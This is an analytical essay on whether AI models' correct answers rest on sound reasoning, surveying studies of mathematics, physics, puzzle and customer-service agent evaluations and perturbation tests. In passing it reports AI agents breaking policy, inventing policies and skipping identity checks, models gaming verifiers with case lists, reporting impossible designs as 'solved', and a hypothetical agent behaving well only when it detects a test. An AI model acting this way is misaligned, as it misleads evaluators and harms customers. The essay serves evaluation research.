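The argument from prediction and the argument that reasons are part of the job support different rules. If the user wants a proof, the sound-reasons rule is enough. A proof is no less valid because its author guessed the theorem first and worked backwards, as mathematicians often do.

Predicting whether a model will succeed again depends on knowing the process that produced its answer, so it requires the actual-reasons rule. In the earlier example, the model crosses out the sixes but writes a division by 16. A grader applying the sound-reasons rule counts this as a sound success and expects it to recur with probability p, but it will recur with probability q. If a model often writes a valid step in place of the shortcut it used, its score for sound reasoning will be almost as misleading as its score for correct answers.

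Evaluators can easily rule out some of these false explanations by checking whether the stated rule produces the model's answer. Beger and colleagues compared each model's stated rule with the grid it produced, and the two matched in more than 90 percent of the cases they examined. If the stated rule would have produced a different grid, the model is unlikely to have used it. A match is weaker evidence than a mismatch because two different rules can produce the same grid, just as cancelling the sixes in 16/64 and dividing top and bottom by 16 both give 1/4. Mitchell calls such stated rules only a first approximation of why a model gave its answer.

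The stronger rule matters most to people who cannot check the model's work later, or who suspect that it behaves differently when someone is watching. Suppose a tester asks an agent to send a customer's medical file to a stranger, and the agent refuses, writing that the file is private. That reason is sound, but if the agent refused only because it recognised a test, it may send the next file. Both the sound-reasons rule and the answer-only rule would pass this agent.

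Some decisions are also wrong because of the real reason behind them, even if a legitimate reason was available. A bank's model might turn down an applicant because of her ethnicity and write that her income is too low. Even if her income is too low, a regulator investigating discrimination needs to know what drove the decision. The Supreme Court had a similar concern when it rejected the contrived explanation for the census question.

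A log of agents' actions and messages is enough for a company that only wants to know whether the agents followed procedure. Cao and colleagues worked from such logs and note that their method cannot detect an agent that acted correctly because of a flawed inference.

### Whether people meet this standard

One objection is that requiring sound reasoning holds machines to a standard that people do not meet. People often reach correct conclusions by hunch or habit and find the arguments afterwards, and their employers mostly judge them by results.

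In jobs that matter, though, people are rarely judged on results alone. According to the Juneau Independent, Alaska's council also asks lawyers to rate judges on their legal ability, fairness and integrity, and interviews people who work with them. In 2026 it took the rare step of advising voters to remove two judges. KTOO's *Alaska Judicial Council takes rare step of recommending ‘no’ votes* (2026) reports that one of them had fallen short on judicial temperament. Her affirmance rate was 100 percent, based on a single appeal. The council objected to her manner, not her reasoning, but it clearly did not think correct rulings were enough.

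A better reply to the objection is that examiners already know a lot about how people pass tests. Someone who can answer a hundred varied questions about contract law has probably learned some contract law. Few people could memorise enough similar questions to manage it any other way, but language models can. Mitchell warns that a test that works well for people may rest on assumptions that fail for systems so good at memorising and exploiting shortcuts. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* for tests designed for AI from the start.

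The formula for changed questions also applies to people. If a person and a model had the same values of A, s, p and q, the formula would predict the same performance for both, and there would be no reason to treat them differently. Beger and colleagues found unintended or incorrect rules behind about 27 percent of o3's correct outputs and 7 percent of people's. That comparison is rough because the people saw pictures while o3 saw numbers, and because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules people gave for correct outputs.

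The objection is stronger against graders who want models to reason as people do. A method can be valid even if no human would use it, and Beger and colleagues accept that unfamiliar reasoning can be an advantage in scientific discovery. The objection also has some force against graders who demand a model's actual reasons where people need only give good ones. If a hospital accepts a doctor's written justification without asking what prompted the diagnosis, it needs a reason to ask more of a model. Evidence that the model's explanations are less reliable than the doctor's would be enough.

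## How often correct answers rest on bad reasoning

In the formula for changed questions, s is the share of a model's correct answers that are unsound successes. Estimates of similar quantities range from 0 to 83 percent. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from what each team counted as a flaw. When three leading models answered hard physics questions, for example, 16 percent of their correct solutions contained a false step, but only about 1 percent depended on one.

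### Two studies that found flaws in at least half

Guo and colleagues collected solutions from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained by rewarding correct final answers. Of the 204 competition problems, 146 asked for an answer and the rest for a proof. The models got 117 of the 146 answers right. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience then checked the reasoning with the official solutions for reference, and each verdict went through three rounds of review by different people. They judged the reasoning sound for 58 of the 117 correct answers, or 49.6 percent.

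The share of correct answers with sound reasoning varied with the source of the problems. It was 28 of 52 for a preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad, 30 of 52 for high-school olympiad problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, and 0 of 13 for problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO).

A score of zero is less surprising given what olympiad problems ask for. Often the task is to find every whole number with some property, and the hard part is proving that there are no others. A model can try small cases, notice that only 1 and 3 work, and write down the right answer without any proof. Guo and colleagues class this as a guess. But 13 answers is a small sample. If one in five such answers were sound, a sample of that size would contain no sound ones about 5 percent of the time.

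The standard is also strict. A solution fails if a single step does not follow, so the unsound half includes harmless arithmetic slips as well as guesses. Guo and colleagues also seem to have mixed up another figure. They write that 57.7 percent of the solutions they sampled from OpenMathReasoning, a public training set and the source of the Art of Problem Solving questions, contain flaws, but their table gives 57.7 percent as the share of correct answers from that source with sound reasoning.

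*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* reports somewhat higher rates for three small open models: 50 percent of correct answers for Mistral-7B, 55 percent for Llama-3-8B and 69 percent for Qwen-2.5-7B. The models answered school mathematics problems, multiple-choice science questions and questions that require facts from more than one source. The study covers 10,734 solutions, including wrong answers, but the rates are based only on the correct ones.

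Three other models judged each step, scoring it 1 if correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. A solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8. The study tested cut-offs from 0.7 to 0.9 and chose 0.8 as the best balance between catching flaws and avoiding false alarms. The choice of cut-off matters most for short solutions, as these invented examples show.

| Step scores | Average | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 0.8 | Cut-off 0.9 |
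|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5 | 0.75 | Sound | Flawed | Flawed |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | Sound | Flawed | Flawed |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.80 | Sound | Sound | Flawed |
| Nine 1s and a 0 | 0.90 | Sound | Sound | Sound |

An average like this measures how much of the writing is bad, which is not quite the same as whether the argument works. The one wrong step in the last row could be where the model guesses the answer, and the solution would still pass at every cut-off. A two-step solution with one imprecise sentence fails at 0.8.

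The paper's opening example raises a different doubt, which is that a model's written working may not show how it got its answer. Asked for 15 percent of 80, a model writes that it will multiply 80 by 0.2, and then that 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but the multiplier should be 0.15. If the model had actually multiplied 80 by 0.2, it would have answered 16. It more likely got 12 some other way and explained it badly, in which case its method may have been fine.

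### Whether the answer depended on the error

Both of those studies used models that are small or now old. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, examined three much stronger ones: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model answered 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test so hard that leading models still missed many of its questions, and wrote its working in numbered steps.

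The researchers looked for the first step in each solution that contained a false claim. Physicists annotated 174 of the 237 solutions, two AI models separately debated all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 (15.6 percent) contained a false step.

Yeadon and colleagues then asked what each of those 24 errors did to the solution:

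| Role of the error | Solutions | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| The model abandoned that line of work or repaired the error | 8 | 5.2% |
| It concerned a side remark | 7 | 4.5% |
| It was a slip in arithmetic or algebra that left the answer unchanged | 7 | 4.5% |
| The argument for the answer relied on it | 2 | 1.3% |

This resembles the harmless-error question that appellate courts ask, and here most of the errors were harmless.

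In the remaining two solutions, the models reached the correct answer by luck. One question was partly about whether a mute on a violin's bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down", but its reason was that an amplitude falls. The frequency does move down, because the mute adds mass. The other question was how many values in a spectrum lie below 14. The model wrongly concluded that two of the values were exactly equal. They are about 11.79 and 11.85, both below 14, so the count was still correct.

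Guo and colleagues found a 50 percent rate of unsound successes and Yeadon and colleagues found 1 percent, but these figures do not show that the rate has fallen over time, because the studies differ in method. Guo and colleagues count logical gaps as errors, while Yeadon and colleagues do not count an omitted proof or an unsupported but plausible claim. Yeadon and colleagues also removed multiple-choice and pure recall questions, which made lucky guesses less likely.

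The low figure is also uncertain. The physicists and the AI debaters agreed on whether a solution contained an error only 79 percent of the time, and the lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24. Yeadon and colleagues also point out that subtle errors are easier to miss in a solution whose answer is known to be correct. The true rate may therefore be higher than 15.6 percent, but the 1.3 percent would come close to Guo and colleagues' figure only if the missed errors were numerous and serious.

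Even the number of correct answers was open to dispute. The researchers closely reviewed 99 questions and judged 16 of the official answers to be wrong or physically meaningless. They kept 79 questions and used corrected answers for 14 of them.

Mathematicians also set different standards for gaps. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) contains two marking policies for AI-written proofs. Suppose a model states a difficult lemma that its proof needs and outlines a sensible route to it, but leaves out the derivation. The policy for olympiad solutions treats the missing derivation as a substantial error even if the final answer is correct. The policy for research-level proofs accepts expert sketches, so it treats the same gap as minor unless the grader can show that the route fails. The same proof could therefore count as unsound under the first policy and sound under the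 second.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a panel of models label each defect in a solution as neutral, minor, major or fatal. The panel found at least one defect worse than neutral in 877 of 1,920 solutions (46 percent) that one open model, Nemotron 3 Super, wrote for a 2026 American mathematics contest. That count includes solutions with wrong answers and solutions with only minor defects. Wang and colleagues did not test whether the panel's severity labels were accurate.

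### Proofs that experts marked in 2026

The best models now score higher on IMO problems than the zero that Guo and colleagues reported. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that officially entered the 2026 olympiad. The olympiad's graders gave its proofs full marks on four of the six problems and one point out of seven on each of the other two. Its total of 30 out of 42 was above the gold-medal cut-off of 29.

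All six proofs had passed the system's own panel of checking models before submission, but two were unsound. Those two count as successes only if passing the panel is the standard, because under the official marking a proof with a serious hole fails. A test that asks for proofs therefore removes most of the problem, as long as the graders are good enough.

Research mathematics is harder to mark. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on problems with unpublished solutions, held its third round in October. Thirty experts graded anonymised solutions to ten problems. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and ProofCouncil, a more expensive system built around Astra, solved nine. A system built on the open model Kimi K3 solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors.

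*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in research mathematics, notes that a problem could count as "solved" even if the solution had minor errors that were easy to correct. The graders scored correctness, exposition and the attribution of earlier work separately. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. If the project had required adequate citations as well as a correct proof, Astra could have passed at most four problems instead of seven, and ProofCouncil at most seven instead of nine. The separate scores are much more useful than a combined score to anyone who wants to know whether the theorems are true.

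### Right verdicts and unintended rules

Outside mathematics, it is often less clear what counts as a sound reason. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) took definitions from an international standard and altered a copy of each. For example, they removed "of a neural network" from the definition of "hyperparameter". They then asked models whether each definition was correct and why. A model that rejected the altered definition of "hyperparameter" on the grounds that a hyperparameter is not a variable would be right for the wrong reason.

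The researchers read 100 explanations of correct verdicts from each model, half for true definitions and half for altered ones. GPT-5.2 with its reasoning mode on gave no wrong reasons, though a sample of 100 can't rule out an actual rate as high as about 3 percent. With the mode off, it gave wrong reasons for 16 percent of the true definitions it accepted and 12 percent of the altered ones it rejected. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse, at 20 and 12 percent.

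But GPT-5.2 was not good at the task. With reasoning on, it accepted only 33 percent of the true definitions. It rejected 96 percent of the altered ones, but that is easier for a model that rejects most definitions. Its explanation for rejecting an altered definition could be accurate even if the rejection came largely from a general tendency to reject. The study had access only to the model's stated reasons, not its actual ones.

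GPT-5.2 often reasoned well but still gave the wrong answer. In 62 percent of the wrong rejections that the researchers sampled, its criticism of the definition was coherent and accurate but applied a stricter standard than the official one. The rate of bad reasoning behind correct answers (s in the formula) can therefore be close to zero even when accuracy (A) is low.

In a study of coloured-grid puzzles, Beger and colleagues found unintended or incorrect rules behind about 27 percent of the correct grids from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, and about 19 percent of those from Claude Sonnet 4. These figures include unintended rules that still fit the puzzle's examples, which Beger and colleagues do not consider incorrect. The 27 percent figure is therefore an upper limit on how often the models' correct grids came from invalid reasoning.

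Gemini got 60 percent of the grids right and Claude 55 percent. Excluding answers that rested on unintended or incorrect rules gives a better measure of how often the models found the intended idea. By that measure, Gemini and Claude are about level at 44 or 45 percent, while o3 stays ahead at about 55 percent.

Classifying the rules took judgement. When four people independently sorted a sample, any two of them agreed about 85 percent of the time on average. Each model also attempted a smaller set of puzzles three times, and its rule fell into the same category every time in only a little over half of the cases, although the overall rates hardly changed. The percentages describe a model's tendencies fairly well but are not much use for predicting how it will solve a particular puzzle.

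### Agents that break rules and still succeed

Studies of agents report some of the highest rates, but they mostly measure conduct. Cao and colleagues regraded customer-service tasks under their six conditions and found that between 27 and 78 percent of successes broke at least one. Applying the conditions changed the ranking of the three models in the retail tasks but not in the airline tasks.

Cao and colleagues also read all 131 airline successes that had failed a condition. They agreed with the AI judge on about 95 percent and sorted the violations by type. Their percentages imply that GPT-5 took 13 actions that the airline's policy did not allow in roughly 120 successes, Kimi took 14 in roughly 96, and Mistral took 23 in roughly 80. We can use these figures to estimate how high the rate could be if only such actions counted.

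| Model | Retail, any violation | Airline, any violation | Airline, disallowed actions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27% | 27% | At most 11% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 56% | 38% | At most 15% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 76% | 78% | At most 29% |

Most of the other violations were false statements to the customer, such as invented policies, made-up flight details or wrong refund totals. These can do real harm, but they don't necessarily mean that a correct booking came from a forbidden step. An agent can change a booking properly and then misquote the baggage rules.

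A few successes were accidental. The program that played the customer sometimes ended the conversation in the same message that confirmed an action, so the agent could not carry it out. In some of these cases the database happened to be in the right state anyway, and the agent passed.

Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, report the highest rate. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a model to turn an agent's instructions into a list of rules, then checks the record of each run against those rules. They applied it to three models' runs on τ²-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect score on 58 runs, and AgentPex found at least one violation in 48 of them (83 percent).

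One of those runs shows what can count as a violation. A customer with seven flight reservations suspected that some of them clashed. The agent found the conflicts and cancelled the two reservations she chose. AgentPex flagged the agent for making subjective comments, including that her itinerary "now makes more sense". It also flagged four messages that combined text to the customer with a tool call, which the airline's instructions forbid. Lastly, it flagged the agent for not looking up the reservations again to confirm the cancellations, a requirement that came from a plan AgentPex had generated for the task.

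Sending text with a tool call accounted for 449 of the 723 violations in Claude's runs. On the most natural reading of the paper, this happened in 128 of the 140 Claude runs. If so, only 12 runs were free of it, including the ten perfect-scoring runs with no violations, so at least 46 of the 48 flagged perfect-scoring runs contained this formatting violation. That makes 83 percent a poor estimate of how often Claude reached the right result improperly, although the rate would not necessarily fall sharply if AgentPex ignored the formatting rule, because some of those runs probably also contained a worse violation.

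Of the other two models, GPT-4.1 sent text with a tool call 29 times and o4-mini never did. However, only o4-mini changed customers' accounts without the required identity check, and it did so seven times. Claude looks far worse on a simple count of these violations, but a company that handles refunds should worry more about o4-mini.

### Why the rates should not be added together

A model might have 100 successes, including 5 where it guessed the answer, another 5 where it skipped an identity check, and another 60 where it put text and a tool call in the same message. Someone could report that 70 percent of its successes were flawed. If the developer then fixed the message format with a line of code, the rate would drop to 10 percent, even though the model would guess and skip identity checks as often as before.

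The three faults also have different consequences for the next task. A model that guessed is unlikely to solve a changed version of the problem (q in the formula is low). Skipping an identity check does harm only when the caller is an impostor. An agent that breaks a formatting rule by sending text with its tool calls will probably keep succeeding, because the breach does not affect the result. A proof with a gap could belong with the guess or with the formatting breach, depending on whether the missing argument can be supplied.

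A formatting breach does not make a success unsound, because the agent did not use the breach to reach the right result. A developer may still have good reasons to track such breaches, for instance if other software depends on the format, but they belong in a separate column.

Sharma and colleagues warn that AgentPex can put one instruction into two lists of rules and penalise the same act twice. This double counting can lower a model's aggregate score, but it does not affect the count of 48 runs, because each run counts once however many violations it contains.

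If an evaluator reports the share of an agent's runs that involved cheating, the figure may include runs in which the agent cheated and still failed, so it is not the share of successes that involved cheating.

Calculating what share of a model's successes involved cheating from how often it cheated requires knowing how often the cheating worked. Suppose a model succeeds in half of its runs and cheats in 8 percent. If its cheating never works, none of its successes involve cheating, and if it always works, 16 percent do. If the model instead cheats in 60 percent of runs and still succeeds in half, the share could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent.

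The table sets out what each rate counts and what it is a share of.

| Source | What counts as a flaw | Share of what | Who judged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Any step that does not follow | Correct olympiad answers | Graduate students | 50% |
| *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* | Average step score below 0.8 | Correct answers from small models | Three models | 50–69% |
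| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false step | Correct physics answers | Physicists, models and the lead author | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | A false step that the answer relied on | Correct physics answers | The research team | 1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Any defect worse than neutral | All solutions, right or wrong | Panel of models | 46% |
| *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | Only one point out of seven | Proofs that the system's own checkers accepted | Official IMO graders | 2 of 6 |
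| First Proof | A proof that needs more than minor corrections | All ten problems | Expert mathematicians | 1 of 10 (ProofCouncil), 3 of 10 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Ejaz and colleagues | A wrong explanation | Sampled correct verdicts on definitions | The research team | 0–20% |
| Beger and colleagues | An unintended or incorrect rule | Correct grids, with colours given as numbers | The research team | 19–27% |
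| Cao and colleagues | A broken policy, false statement or neglected request | Successful customer-service runs | GPT-5, with human checks | 27–78% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Any breach of an extracted rule or predicted plan | Perfect-scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet runs | GPT-5 mini | 83% |

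## Whether unsound successes fail on changed problems

Unsound successes matter for prediction only if they are less likely to be repeated than sound ones (q is lower than p). Evaluators can look for unrepeatable successes without reading the reasoning by changing a problem so that a sound method still works but a suspected shortcut fails.

### Four ways to change a problem

The table applies the main kinds of change to the question of simplifying 16/64.

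| Change | New question | Sound answer | Answer from crossing out digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | Simplify 13/39 | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Irrelevant addition | A jar bought 6 years ago holds 64 sweets, and 16 are red. What fraction are red? | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Needed information removed | Simplify 16/6_, where a blot hides the last digit | Nobody can tell | None |
| Unsolvable version | Find a whole number n for which 16/65 = 1/n | There is none | n = 5 |

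Each change exposes only the shortcuts that it stops from working. The pupil who crosses out digits still gets the sweets question right, because the extra 6 doesn't affect the trick. That question would expose a pupil who tries to use every number on the page. The blot would expose one who had memorised the answer to 16/64 and writes 1/4 anyway. Even new numbers can fail to expose the pupil who crosses out digits, since crossing out the 9s in 19/95 gives the correct answer, 1/5.

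Someone with a sound method can also fail a changed problem. A pupil who knows how to divide by a common factor could still fail to reduce 1378/4134 to 1/3.

### New numbers and altered puzzles

That difficulty affected GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test. Its designers took 100 school mathematics problems from a public benchmark and wrote 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. They reported that 25 models consistently did worse on the new versions, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning ability.

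Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of those models. The 50 versions of each question are not independent, and when the analysis allowed for this, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for the result in four of the eight. For five of the eight, the change stopped being significant when the researchers presented the worked examples in the prompt in any of four other formats.

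Models' errors on changed problems can be better evidence of unsound reasoning than their lower scores. *MATH-Perturb* (2025) describes simple and hard changes to 279 difficult competition problems. All the models did worse after the hard changes. That could just mean the problems had become harder, but many of the errors came from applying a memorised technique without checking that it still applied. *Phantom Recall* (2025) reports a similar pattern for 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the variants, often because they gave the original puzzle's stock solution.

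Newer models cope well with some alterations. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) disguises the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47 and 53 percent for two open models. It fell by 52 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, but that model refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols, so its score is weak evidence of how it solved the originals.

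### Irrelevant passages in an economics exam

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without an added passage. The passage, typically 37 words long, looked relevant but changed neither the answer nor the method. When the models had to explain their answers, accuracy fell from 62.2 percent without the passage to 49.1 percent with it. Another model compared the explanations with worked solutions, and the share it marked as correct reasoning fell from 57.9 to 45.9 percent.

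Adding the passage made 37 of the 38 models do worse, whether or not they were asked for an explanation. Models that reason by default lost 11 points and models with no reasoning mode lost 14, a difference that could easily be chance. The final answer followed from the written reasoning about as often with the passage as without it, so the wrong answers were hard to spot from their form.

Akimitsu concludes that a test like this shows how much of a score depends on the wording of the problems. That is reasonable if it means that the models' success is fragile, but it does not show that their reasoning on the original problems was unsound. A model might solve the original properly, then make a mistake on the altered version because of the distraction.

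The average loss also understates the loss on problems a model can usually solve. In about a fifth of the model–problem pairs for which Akimitsu had difficulty ratings, the model never solved the original, so adding a passage could not make it do worse. Among pairs where the model solved the original at least half the time, the loss was 21 points. Some of that larger loss may come from the selection, because choosing pairs by past success includes a few where the model got lucky.

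### Medical questions without the picture

Removing information tests whether a model needed it. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, a Microsoft study, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice medical questions. On questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, GPT-5 scored 80.9 percent with the images and 67.6 percent without them. On questions from *JAMA*, another medical journal, its score fell only from 86.6 to 82.9 percent. A doctor could probably answer many of the *JAMA* questions from the text alone, so a correct answer without the image does not necessarily come from a shortcut.

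The researchers therefore selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed required the image. GPT-5 answered 66.3 percent correctly with the image and 37.7 percent without it. Random guessing among the five options would give 20 percent. GPT-4o scored only 3.4 percent without the image because it often refused to answer, which is the sound response.

When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, GPT-5's score without the image dropped to 20 percent, no better than guessing. They suggest that the models had learned which answers tend to go with which questions and options, or had memorised questions that were available online.

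The test shows that a shortcut was available on the questions GPT-5 answered correctly without the image, but the model may still have read the image when it had one. Dividing 37.7 by 66.3 therefore doesn't show that more than half of its correct answers were unsound.

Another test by Gu and colleagues gives some evidence that GPT-5 did use the images. For 40 questions, they swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. A model that ignored images would have kept its old answers, so it would have scored close to zero on the questions it had originally answered correctly. GPT-5's score fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, so it must have used the new image for many of the questions. The remaining failures are hard to interpret because, as they acknowledge, some of the new images may have been harder to read.

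### Planting right and wrong answers

An agent that can search for information may come across the answer, and its success then does not show that it could have worked the answer out. Luo and Peng built the AcquaBench benchmark to measure how much scores depend on finding answers this way. Its questions come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage.

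They ran each question under three conditions. In the first, the model had only the information the benchmark permits. In the second, they added a sentence to one passage stating the correct answer. In the third, they replaced the correct answer in that sentence with a wrong one of the same type and roughly the same length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in the main experiment.

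| Model | Permitted information only | Correct answer planted | Wrong answer planted | Correct minus wrong, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.0 | 70.9 | 45.0 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.0 | 83.9 | 60.0 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72.0 | 83.3 | 64.3 | 19.1 |

The planted sentence with the wrong answer serves as a control, because any extra sentence might help or distract a model regardless of its content. The two planted sentences differed only in the answer they contained, so the gap of 19.1 to 25.9 points shows that the models were following that answer. In one run, a model with only permitted information could not name the screenwriter of Alain Resnais's second film. It correctly answered Alain Robbe-Grillet when the planted sentence named him, and it repeated the wrong name when the planted sentence contained that instead.

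Both planted answers contribute to the gap. Compared with runs where no answer was planted, planting the correct answer raised scores by 11 to 18 points, and planting the wrong one lowered them by 7 to 8.

Planting the correct answer also hid a difference between two models. With permitted information only, Qwen2.5-32B led Qwen2.5-14B by 5.0 points, though this lead was uncertain (95 percent interval 0.2 to 10.2). With the correct answer planted, the difference was −0.6 points (−5.2 to 4.1), which does not establish that the order reversed. An evaluator who did not know that the answers were available would have judged the two models about equally good.

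Reading the log does not always reveal what happened. In the main experiment, a simple program could pick out most of the successes that depended on the plant by looking for a passage containing both the question's words and the model's answer. Luo and Peng then split the information between two passages. For one question, they put a film's dedication to someone with a code name in one passage and identified that person as Sam Phillips in another. The correct plant still beat the wrong one by 11.8 and 14.6 points in the two models they tested, but the program no longer worked.

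In another variant, Luo and Peng planted the correct answer under a different name or spelling, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.5 points lower than with nothing planted. The scoring program compares the wording of an answer with the key, so it may have marked correct answers wrong.

AcquaBench has other limits. The models are small and date from 2024. All the questions come from one family, and the main experiment favours questions with short answers. Luo and Peng ran each question through four interfaces, such as document search and a memory tool, but all four used the same search engine, so they are not four independent tests. Luo and Peng also planted the answers themselves, so their results cannot show how often agents find leaked answers in ordinary benchmarks.

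Believing a planted sentence is not always bad reasoning either. A model whose job is to answer from documents has good reason to trust a document that states the answer plainly. The success is unsound only if the evaluation forbids that source, which depends on how the designer defined the record.

### Solvable and unsolvable versions

A model that solves problems by following a familiar pattern may still calculate an answer when a problem has no solution. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the same 100 school problems that GSM-Symbolic used. The four models tested, all small or now old, reliably declined to answer when essential information was missing, but tended to calculate an answer when the problem rested on an impossible premise.

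Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, used engineering problems to run a similar test on twelve newer models. Some problems involved a steel beam that collapses under too heavy a load, and others a spinning disk that bursts at too high a speed. If the stated load would make the beam collapse, a question about the forces left inside it after unloading has no answer, so the model should report that it cannot solve the problem.

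| Model | Valid beams solved | Impossible beams rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 2 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The test also needs solvable versions, as GPT-6-Luna's results show. The model would rank near the top if scored only on impossible beams, but it solved almost none of the valid beams and wrongly rejected 18 of the 38 valid beams and disks.

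When Yang and Wang asked Opus 5 separately for the collapse load or burst speed, it calculated the limit accurately in all ten cases, even though its answers to the design problems look as if it put numbers into formulas without checking whether they made sense. They also examined 74 impossible designs that Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had accepted. In 27 of the replies, all from the two Opus models, the text stated or showed that the load or speed exceeded the limit but still reported the problem as "solved".

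In a further experiment with 40 new impossible designs, Opus 5 accepted 21 when it had to give a full answer with a single status. When asked only whether the beam or disk could reach the stated load or speed, it rejected all 40 and did not wrongly reject any of 40 valid designs. It could recognise an impossible design but often failed to reject it when giving a full answer, so its failures on the full questions are poor evidence that it had solved the valid ones by a shortcut.

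Some of the failures also came from an ambiguity in the beam problems. Two beam sections of different strength met at a support, and the text did not state which one set the limit there. Choosing the stronger one made 14 of the 20 impossible beams solvable. But the ambiguity was not the only cause, because Opus 5 still accepted 15 of the 20 after Yang and Wang spelled out the rule.

Unsolvable versions can introduce their own shortcut. In an earlier set of problems by Yang and Wang, the stated load or speed alone almost perfectly predicted which designs were impossible, so a model could have done well just by rejecting unusual numbers. They removed that clue from the new set by drawing the valid and impossible designs from the same range of loads and speeds.

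### Whether flawed reasoning predicts the failures

A fall in accuracy does not show that the answers with flawed reasoning were the ones that failed. Suppose a model gets 100 problems right, with sound reasoning for 50 and flawed reasoning for the other 50, and then gets 80 of the changed versions right. The same 80 could arise in very different ways:

| If flawed reasoning | Changed versions solved after sound reasoning | Changed versions solved after flawed reasoning | Total |
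|---|---|---|---|
| Makes failure more likely | 48 of 50 | 32 of 50 | 80 |
| Makes no difference | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 |
| Makes failure less likely | 35 of 50 | 45 of 50 | 80 |

To tell these apart, researchers have to grade the reasoning behind each correct answer and then test the AI on a changed version of the same problem. Few studies do this, although several come close.

*Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) calculates robustness only for questions that a model first answered correctly, which leaves out problems it could never solve. But the score combines correct answers that had sound reasoning with those that had flawed reasoning. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that an AI judge rated reasoning about 2 points lower out of 100 on altered questions, and that correct answers tended to have better-rated reasoning. The second finding compares reasoning and correctness within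 the same response, so it doesn't show whether better reasoning on one version of a question predicts success on the next.

Akimitsu collected most of the marks needed to test whether answers reached through unsound reasoning fail when the problem changes, since a judge scored both the answer and the reasoning on each version of every economics problem. The main analysis reports the falls in answer and reasoning scores separately. It does not split the correct answers by the quality of their reasoning, but anyone with the individual marks could do so.

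In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) recheck individual answers on a changed problem without asking the model again. The task is to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others west. A sound answer might be that trains with a red car go east. Some models instead listed the eastbound trains by name, which also fits the examples. When the researchers renamed the trains and checked the same answers again, the rule about red cars still worked but the list did not.

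GPT-5-mini produced no such lists at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium effort and 84 at high effort. GPT-5 sometimes produced a list that looked like a rule but named individual cars. The renaming test is a clean way to find shortcuts, but it cannot show how often they fail, because Helff and colleagues define a shortcut as an answer that passes the original check and fails the renamed one. The test also works only when the answer is itself a general rule, because a bare answer such as 1/4 contains no names to change.

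Flawed reasoning may not always lead to failure, since most of the false steps that Yeadon and colleagues found behind correct physics answers were harmless.

Even when the argument relied on the error, the outcome depends on how the problem is changed, so even a single error has no single q. The model that counted the values below 14 wrongly treated two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, as equal. Its count would probably still be right if the threshold moved to 13, but at 11.82 it would have to count both values or neither, and would get the wrong answer.

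A direct study would also have to account for difficulty. Flawed reasoning is probably more common on hard problems, and models may fail changed versions of hard problems more often whether or not their original reasoning was sound. Comparing problems of similar difficulty would help separate the effect of flawed reasoning from the effect of difficulty. Asking the original question again would show how often models fail without any change to the problem.

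The researchers should also collect several attempts at each original problem. A model might write flawed arguments in four of ten attempts, and the flaws in any particular attempt would not carry over to its attempt at the changed version. The share of flawed arguments across attempts is therefore a better predictor to test than the quality of a single argument.

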